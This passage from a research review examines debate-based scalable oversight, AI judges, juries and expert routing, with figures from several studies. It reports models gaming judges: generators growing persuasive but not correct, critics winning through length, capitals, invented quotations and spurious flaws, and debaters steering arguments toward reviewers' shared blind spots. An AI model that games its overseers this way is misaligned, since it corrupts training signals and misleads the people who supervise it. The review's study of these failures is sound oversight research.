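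They also tried two remedies that did not use a critic. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write her work in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking.

Debate still worked fairly well with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning in private and limited its response to under 50 words. This judge was easier to hack, but when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

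All these measurements relied on a mathematics answer key that the debaters and the judge never saw. Without it, Kenton and colleagues would have known only that the judge's approval was rising, which happened whether or not Alice was improving. To measure the same thing in medicine, they would have needed doctors to check answers throughout training. An AI judge may also find it harder outside mathematics to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, because a mathematical mistake is easier to prove than a bad judgment about treatment.

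### A critic who shouts

Bob can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy collapsed. In the successful runs, Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and received less reward if he went over. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training.

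Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for containing a catastrophic flaw. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In most runs, his instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, since he earned a reward only when the judge sided against Alice.

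Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if Bob lies, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. His job is to attack that answer as hard as a lawyer would. They worry more that the word limit might stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. This concern seems right, especially outside maths. A hundred words may be enough to identify a faulty step in an equation, but too few to explain why a treatment is wrong for a patient with three other illnesses.

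In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to write harsh, spurious critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Wells and colleagues found that judge hacking got worse, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced it.

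One likely reason is the difficulty of the problems. Kenton and colleagues note that the model Wells and colleagues used had largely mastered its problems before training began. If a generator is right 95% of the time, the critic has a real mistake to point out in only 5% of solutions, and can win the rest only by misleading the judge. In the DeepMind study, Alice still got about a quarter of the problems wrong at her best, so Bob could earn more of his reward by pointing out real mistakes.

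Difficulty has the opposite effect on the generator. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) correctly predicted before training which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first, and saw exploitation only on hard problems. Debate training may therefore need problems easy enough for the generator to earn rewards without exploiting the judge, but hard enough to leave the critic something to find.

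The word limit could matter just as much. Bob behaved much like the other critic until Kenton and colleagues restricted him, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Neither study shows that training makes a critic honest, though the DeepMind study shows that a dishonest critic can still be useful if something limits the damage.

### When a critic's advice is worth having

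A critic can help a judge only if it notices mistakes that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this by treating debate as a way to label answers for later training. A stronger model answered a coding or logic problem, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge labelled the answer right or wrong. For comparison, other judges heard only from the model that gave the answer.

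The table shows the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to labelling right answers and labelling wrong ones. The last column comes from a review of the judges' correct verdicts and shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked the work itself |
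|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where debate helped, judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer is the more important error to prevent in training, because it rewards the model for being wrong.

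There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two cases, so it's hard to say which matters more. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added maths problems and described the pattern more simply, as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

Kenton and colleagues found further evidence that a good critic isn't enough. When they trained Bob separately with the answer key, he learned to tell Alice's right answers from her wrong ones. But when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for him to learn what would persuade it.

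The studies' results also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favouring those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Favouring the strongest critiques did not measurably improve results over using ordinary ones. In the DeepMind study, however, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the model it was criticising.

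The training method probably explains much of this disagreement. Sampling can find only arguments that the model already makes occasionally. It also treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one problem and using it on the next. In a long training run, Alice has time to learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia's main results also come from only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from better critics.

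Training may explain the conflicting results on rebuttals as well. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing beyond the critic's first statement. Their models had no training in debate, so the critics hadn't learned to bluff. In the DeepMind study with the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations or accused Alice of misreading the problem, which gave her something to correct. The type of task matters too, since Arcadia found that rebuttals improved accuracy on coding and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

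### A better judge or a smaller gap

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Developers need to know whether a more capable judge would solve the problem, or whether the judge has to keep up with the model it supervises. In October 2026, Wang tested whether the judge's ability matters more than the capability gap between judge and model, using 12 pairings of small models on grade-school maths problems.

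Wang measured how much of its initial resistance to wrong answers a judge lost during training. For example, a judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accepted 26.5% of a small model's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, so it lost (86 − 26.5) ÷ (100 − 26.5), or 81%, of its resistance. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start generally lost less, with a correlation of −0.69 across the pairings. Within each family of models, the larger judge kept more of its resistance.

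The capability gap between judge and model was a poor predictor of how quickly hacking began. Wang compared two pairings in which the judge was more capable than the model it supervised. The judge with the bigger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner, although it should have held out at least as long. Wang concludes, however, that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it was about as good at maths. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a clearly outmatched judge, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

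*More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives some reason to think the gap still matters. It tested models of three sizes and measured how often the original, untrained judge accepted wrong answers. The rate rose from 65% to 89% at the smallest size, from 44% to 93% at the middle size and from 60% to 89% at the largest. Larger judges ended up accepting wrong answers at least as often when the models they judged were larger too. Elasky and colleagues also cite work on several oversight games in which success fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

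Ability alone doesn't determine how well a judge resists. Among Wang's judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a Qwen model lost 37% of its resistance, a Llama model 67%, and an OLMo model 85%. Developers would have to test each judge under training pressure instead of relying on its size or benchmark scores.

### Models that miss the same mistakes

Debate catches a mistake only if the critic or the judge can recognise it. In the DeepMind study, Alice and Bob were the same model and the judge came from the same family. If all three had learned a false rule from similar training data, Alice could apply it and Bob might not object. The judge would then have no reason to doubt her, and training would reward the error. In Elasky's experiments, the critic was also a copy of the model that gave the answer, and the judge usually came from the same developer.

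Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They had to allow for chance, because two very accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A simple measure of similarity is

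(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two models actually match on 94% of questions. The measure is then (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. In this case, each model makes 70% of its mistakes on questions the other also gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues used a more refined version that also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

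Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The bias remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

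Developers could use a judge from another company, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. The models they tested are now old and the test was multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current models writing long answers. If it does, outside judges will become less independent as developers come to rely on them more.

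Goel and colleagues had weaker models label training data for stronger ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two models' errors were less similar at the start. A somewhat less capable judge with different weaknesses might therefore be more useful than a stronger one that closely resembles the model being trained. None of the debate training studies has tested this.

### The work left for experts

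With an AI judge, experts no longer have to decide each training debate, which is their largest job. The ten million debates in the earlier estimate would no longer require $275 million worth of specialists' time. Experts also don't have to label every training answer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. To set the word limit, for example, somebody had to notice that Bob was winning with long critiques, work out that this was harming Alice, and choose a limit that solved the problem. DeepMind's researchers had an answer key to guide them. In medicine, doctors would have to provide that evidence and also decide what counts as a good answer.

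Answer keys need expert attention too. While running debates on a coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found tests that didn't match the problem descriptions, and produced a corrected version. They advise checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge, which also requires reliable answers to compare them with.

Auditing the judge could take the most time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions on a sample of 15 code directories until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, its verdicts matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. Experts therefore need to audit a judge on cases that nobody used to adjust it.

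A single audit before training isn't enough. An audit of Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge at the start would have found that it accepted about a quarter of wrong answers, but would have given no sign that it would later accept most of them. Experts have to keep checking the model's answers as training changes them.

Auditing a judge is affordable, because about 1,000 expert verdicts are enough to estimate its accuracy to within roughly three percentage points. Collecting them would take about 230 hours at ExpertQA's pace and cost around $25,000 at Mercor's average rate. Ten audits during training would cost about $250,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of having specialists decide ten million debates.

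Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that researchers could use a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for ground truth on tasks with no answer key. That would save even more expert time, but it would be risky as the only check, given the findings on shared mistakes. Doctors auditing a medical judge would easily spot an answer written to look like the judge's own output. They might also catch an error that every AI model makes, but they would still miss the mistakes that doctors tend to make.

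## What happens when judges make the same mistakes?

Adding more doctors to audit an AI judge helps only if they don't make the same mistakes as the first ones. Averaging judgments reduces random errors, such as misreading a dose, because these errors vary from one judge to the next. It doesn't remove systematic errors, which judges make repeatedly and in the same direction.

Suppose eleven people vote on whether the patient with the swollen knee, who takes warfarin, can safely take ibuprofen. If each has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such people, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if all eleven believe that any painkiller sold without a prescription is safe with other medicines, they will all wrongly vote yes. Adding ninety people with the same belief would only make the wrong answer look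 more certain.

Most groups make both kinds of error. The table shows an invented set of 100 questions, 20 of which involve a common misconception.

| Questions | One judge is right | A majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 without a misconception | 70% | 92% |
| 20 with a misconception | 20% | 1% |
| All 100 | 60% | 74% |

Voting helps almost as much here as it did with fully independent judges, so the jury would look successful on an ordinary test. But voting eliminates nearly all of the few correct answers on the 20 questions with a misconception.

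### Leading a debate to a blind spot

Those 20 questions matter far more in debate training, because the debaters influence what the judge has to decide. *AI safety via debate* had already raised the concern that judges might favour what they believe. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) added that a debater might find and exploit a "bug" in the human judge, as a player might in a game. The debater might even offer bribes or make threats, which work as long as the judge believes them.

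Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's cognitive blind spots.

In the knee debate, Bob could argue for ibuprofen by claiming that a painkiller sold without a prescription is safe to take with warfarin. Alice correctly attacks that claim, which brings the debate to the right step, but she loses because the judge shares the misconception. Bob can win this way without knowing that the claim is false. If arguments like this keep winning, training will make them more common.

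A judge who is wrong about 1% of medical questions would make few mistakes on a random sample. But debaters who had learned which questions those were could steer nearly every debate to one of them.

The theorems about debate do not cover this failure. As Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so the jurors who approved the ibuprofen would be right by definition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, explicitly assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions people actually judge. Accuracy on ordinary exam questions is weak evidence for that assumption, because trained debaters may bring very different questions to the judge.

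### When a jury helps

Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate, as a partial remedy. A trick that works on one juror may fail on the others. This helps only if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If they share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error, as it did on the 20 misconception questions.

Even a modest correlation greatly reduces what extra jurors add. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, implies that *K* judges reduce random variation only as much as this number of independent judges would:

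*K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) × *c*)

Here *c* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If *c* is 0.2, eleven judges are equivalent to about 3.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five. Each extra judge still adds to the cost. At 15 minutes each and Mercor's average of $110 an hour, eleven specialists would cost about $300 per debate, compared with $27.50 for one.

The confidence-weighted vote in Carro and colleagues' experiment is the best human result for juries, but the conditions were favourable. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the topic, so many groups probably included someone who started on the right side. A debater trained to win would have reason to look for topics that almost everyone starts out wrong about. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results measure how juries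 do on average, not against a debater searching for their weaknesses.

Letting judges talk to each other can make their errors more alike. Carro and colleagues gave true or false general beliefs to copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had them discuss debates in panels of three. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%.

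People may behave differently, but a developer using a jury still has good reason to record each verdict before any discussion, so that there is at least a record of what a correct minority thought.

### Checking an answer that you already expect to be right

Jurors who never meet can still end up with correlated errors if they all read the same AI answer first. The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how hard it can be to recover from such an answer, even with time to check it. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, a participant:

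1. gave a probability for each answer without help;
2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
3. revised the probabilities;
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using chatbots;
5. gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, but GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

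Doing research made participants more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, whereas people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less sure of a wrong answer as they learn more about it. When they found nothing to contradict an answer, many participants took that as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

The list of research questions may have failed partly because it came from the model that had made the mistake, and a model that hasn't detected its own error is unlikely to direct a reviewer to it. Specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

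The results do not show that debate would fail in the same way, because nobody argued against GPT-4's answer. In their smaller preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both sides made people more cautious. After talking to the model, participants who had read both sides roughly tripled the odds they gave its answer, while the others raised them about fivefold. This suggests showing jurors the debate before they learn which answer the model gave. That may be difficult, because a reviewer who knows that a model is usually right can often guess its answer.

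### The mistakes that survive review

A model can learn to exploit reviewers' shared errors even when no debater is trying to mislead anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by four researchers at AISI, argues this about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

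The argument starts from research tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not those that reviewers miss. The missed mistakes therefore make up a growing share of those that remain.

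Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a body of work, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. Training then removes nine-tenths of the mistakes that reviewers can catch and none of the others. The agent now makes 19 mistakes, and reviewers catch nine. The number they catch has fallen tenfold, while the number they miss is still ten. The work is better, but reviewers who judge it by the mistakes they find will be far too confident in it.

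People may also not think to look for some of the remaining mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under evaluation that it is being tested for hidden goals. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not check for it.

Shared errors also weaken conclusions drawn from many studies. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that research done by AIs will have more hidden dependencies like this, because copies of one model may write all the papers. It also argues that existing debate protocols have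 no good way to combine uncertain findings whose errors are related.

It is uncertain how quickly this would happen in practice. In the earlier experiments, training raised evaluators' approval much more than accuracy, which supports the basic mechanism, but those experiments used questions with known answers. Nobody can count the mistakes that reviewers miss on the tasks that worry the AISI researchers most.

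### Building human error into the rules

In 2025 Irving, by then at AISI, proposed changing the rules of debate so that a wrong human answer would not necessarily decide the result. If people's errors are random, asking enough people can average them out. If the errors are systematic, the debate has to reach the conclusion through different questions. Irving starts by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

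Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may replace some of the human judge's answers with any others he likes, as long as his rule for choosing which ones to replace would apply to no more than a fraction ε of questions. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when her argument would still hold if any such fraction of the answers were wrong.

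Suppose Alice needs a majority of the 99 research papers in the earlier example to support her claim. If the answers about these papers are the only ones that count and ε is 10%, Bob can overrule nine of them. If people judge that 66 papers support her, she still has 57 and wins. If they judge that only 55 do, she is left with 46 and loses. If she also loses when she argues for the opposite claim, the protocol should report that it is uncertain, because a plausible number of human errors could change the answer either way.

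The protocol by Li and colleagues also rejects fragile arguments, but it treats the human judge's verdict on the last subclaim as correct. Chen and colleagues consider their robustness requirement a natural safeguard because people make mistakes anyway. Irving's rule instead lets Bob override the judge directly.

Bob can't write down in advance which of all possible answers he would overrule, so Irving borrows the idea of saved copies from cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a person answers a question, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject the answer, and then reset him. They also test Cliff on a sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many answers. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate began, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

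A commenter asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that, for some questions, developers could roughly estimate the error rate by comparing ordinary answers with better ones from a team with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful for its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people may make more errors than that. The first option is better, but it can't reveal mistakes that the expert team also makes.

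It also matters which set of questions the fraction is measured over. If ε is 1% of the medical questions people normally ask, and fewer than 1% of those concern warfarin, Bob could reject every human answer about warfarin. Alice could then never win a debate about the drug by relying on human judgment, no matter how reliable people were on the subject. The same commenter raised a more abstract version of this problem.

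Measuring ε over the questions that arise in debates would be a more sensible way to limit Bob. Developers can observe those questions by watching trained debaters. But debaters may have chosen the questions because people get them wrong, and developers would have to show that people rarely do. Irving's proposal therefore makes the assumption about human error explicit, but doesn't provide a way to show that it's true.

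### Would more expert time help?

Whole fields of experts can be wrong together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light needed to travel through. A jury of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have voted almost unanimously that it existed, and another year of deliberation might not have helped. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

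There is less direct evidence about experts who oversee AI. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may be weaker in expert judges, who find the answers easier to evaluate. They also warn that highly trained judges may assume a model is competent. In their main experiment, legal or medical experience did not significantly improve participants' judgments. This result is weak evidence about expertise because the analysis pooled all four subjects, so a participant's legal experience counted even on questions about surgery.

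*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment separately from limited attention and from the difficulty of verifying work that requires expertise. More expert hours relieve the shortage of attention, and better experts make verification easier, but neither necessarily removes a bias that the experts share. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists the value of extra time per judgment as an open question, since raters who think for longer also produce less training data.

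More expert time would still reduce random errors, and it could reduce some systematic ones if the experts differed enough. If the correlation between doctors' errors is 0.2, expanding a panel from five doctors to eleven more than doubles the price but improves its judgment by less than one independent doctor would. A pharmacist, who has different training and notices different mistakes, may help more than a sixth doctor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also suggests better training for judges and structured methods for combining expert opinions, but says these measures probably won't be enough by themselves.

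Evidence that did not depend on the physicists' opinions finally corrected them. In medicine, clinical trials and patients' outcomes can do the same, though sometimes only after patients have been harmed. Developers have fewer chances to learn this way about a dangerous AI system, because the result that proves the reviewers wrong may be the disaster they were trying to prevent.

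## How can each hour of expert time supervise more?

Until outcomes settle a question, developers depend on expert judgment, but they don't have to apply it equally to every answer. A doctor who checks every answer from the health model will spend most of her time confirming correct answers. If developers could identify the answers most likely to be wrong, she could check those and leave the rest to an AI rater, a model that judges answers.

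### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this kind of routing at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, and careful human raters had already established which were accurate. An AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and reached a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. People decided whenever that share was 62% or less.

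| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people voting on doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People had to judge only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI rater was more accurate than people overall, but on those 280 it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Routing improves accuracy only if there is a group of cases on which people are more accurate than the AI, and the AI's confidence can be used to identify them.

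This method can't catch mistakes that the AI rater makes confidently. The published percentages imply that about 125 of the rater's errors were on sentences that no person saw, which is three-quarters of the errors left in the most accurate version. In training, such errors would also make judge hacking possible.

The 15% figure may not carry over to experts. The raters were online workers, and Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. Specialists would probably be more accurate than the AI rater on more sentences, so the most accurate threshold might send them a larger share.

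### Evidence without a verdict

AI can also help people judge the cases they receive. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI rater's work on the doubtful sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, showing raters only its search results and selected quotes raised their individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw this evidence scored 64.0% and those who didn't scored 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

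Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict took raters' accuracy to 86% where the AI was right. But where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help, so there was no significant gain overall. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while a verdict alone had no significant effect of this kind.

Raters had read several warnings that the material might mislead them. Raters shown only quotes have to reach their own conclusion instead of accepting the AI's verdict and reasons. Genuine quotes can also help when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Showing the AI's verdict is riskier with routing, because the cases sent to people are those on which the AI is wrong about 40% of the time.

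One group of raters saw something close to a debate, with AI arguments both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than raters without help. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides, so they may have ignored its arguments.

The benefit of evidence also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. Routing without assistance now reached 90.3%. Some of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, because Jain and colleagues had let previous participants return for that experiment. Experts probably resemble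 the practised raters more than the new ones, so a tool that helps beginners may not help doctors.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

If experts check only the answers a model is less confident about, the time saved depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. A typical audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, then gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, the test had to show with 95% confidence that the agent and clinician together were right at least 76% of the time.

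Working alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5%. To meet the target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. If the health model's 100,000 daily answers followed the same pattern, that difference would be 9,600 answers to review a day, or about 2,200 hours of doctors' time at ExpertQA's pace.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Across pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Guessing would give 50%, so neither signal was strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only usable threshold the procedure could find for it sent every case to a clinician.

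Comparing models at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by a wide margin. Overshooting doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 reached higher combined accuracy (85.6% against 82.8%) with less review.

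A bigger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases, and Chatrath and colleagues simply assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of those they received. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%. Real reviewers may fall short, partly because routing gives them the harder cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

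The savings also shrink quickly as the target rises. At an 85% target, reviewers had to check more than 90% of each agent's cases. This is partly because the method adds a five-point margin when choosing the threshold. The margin raises the target to 90%, the most the assumed reviewers could achieve even if they saw every case.

### Experts who can only rule things out

Routing still needs someone who can judge the cases the AI can't. For an illness that could belong to any of several specialties, there may be no such person. But a cardiologist who can't name the illness can often say that it isn't a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from judgments like these. They call each one a complementary label, which rules out a wrong answer without identifying the right one.

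1. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field.
2. The organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in that field.
3. A yes gives an ordinary label. A no gives a complementary label.
4. The organisers count how often a complementary label matches the model's answer, which means that a specialist has ruled out what the model said.

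If the model is wrong, its answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and a randomly chosen wrong option will match it one time in *K* − 1. The match rate is therefore the model's error rate divided by *K* − 1, which gives

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × match rate

With four options and a match rate of 10%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Nobody needs to know the right answer to the questions that got a "no".

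However, each complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A* complementary ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. In the first case, fewer questions are needed than 3.9 per ordinary label, because a quarter of the specialists will happen to be asked about the right answer and say yes, which gives an ordinary label. A thousand questions then give 250 ordinary labels and 750 complementary ones, which together are as precise as about 444 ordinary labels.

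The experimental results match the arithmetic. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, 300 complementary labels gave an estimate of 92.7% for a model's accuracy, the same as the full answer key, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error was 1.5 points with 300 ordinary labels and 1.1 with both kinds combined. The method did badly on a task that involved sorting a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Complementary labels alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

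Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to score designs in two programs that automatically search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on science questions, maths problems and medical abstracts. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers tried two scoring formulas and reported whichever did better on validation questions.

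All these experiments took their labels from answer keys, so no specialist had to rule anything out. The results confirm the statistics, but they don't show whether specialists can make these judgments reliably.

### When the wrong option isn't random

The formula requires every wrong option to have the same chance of becoming the label. Picking the specialist at random guarantees this only if the specialists answer correctly.

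If the organisers instead let experts choose which option to rule out, the experts would tend to pick obviously wrong ones, while a model's mistakes tend to be plausible. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on four-option questions, and the experts' choice matches its answer in one of every ten mistakes instead of one in three. The match rate would then be 3%, and the formula would give an accuracy of 91%.

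Random selection prevents that but not shared mistakes. Suppose that when the same model gives a wrong answer, the specialist in that answer's field wrongly agrees half the time. Those cases then get false ordinary labels instead of complementary ones. The match rate falls from 10% to about 5.3%, and the estimated accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. Specialists who wrongly reject cases in their own field lower the estimate. If they make only this mistake, 10% of the time and regardless of the model's answer, the estimate falls from 70% to 64%.

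Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to existing versions of the method for such cases. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. They suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into such a list. For example, when a product fails for an unknown reason, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether theirs is at fault.

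The method allows some use of experts on questions that no single expert could settle. It may not save any time per question, since a cardiologist might have to read the whole record to rule out heart disease.

### Writing the criteria once

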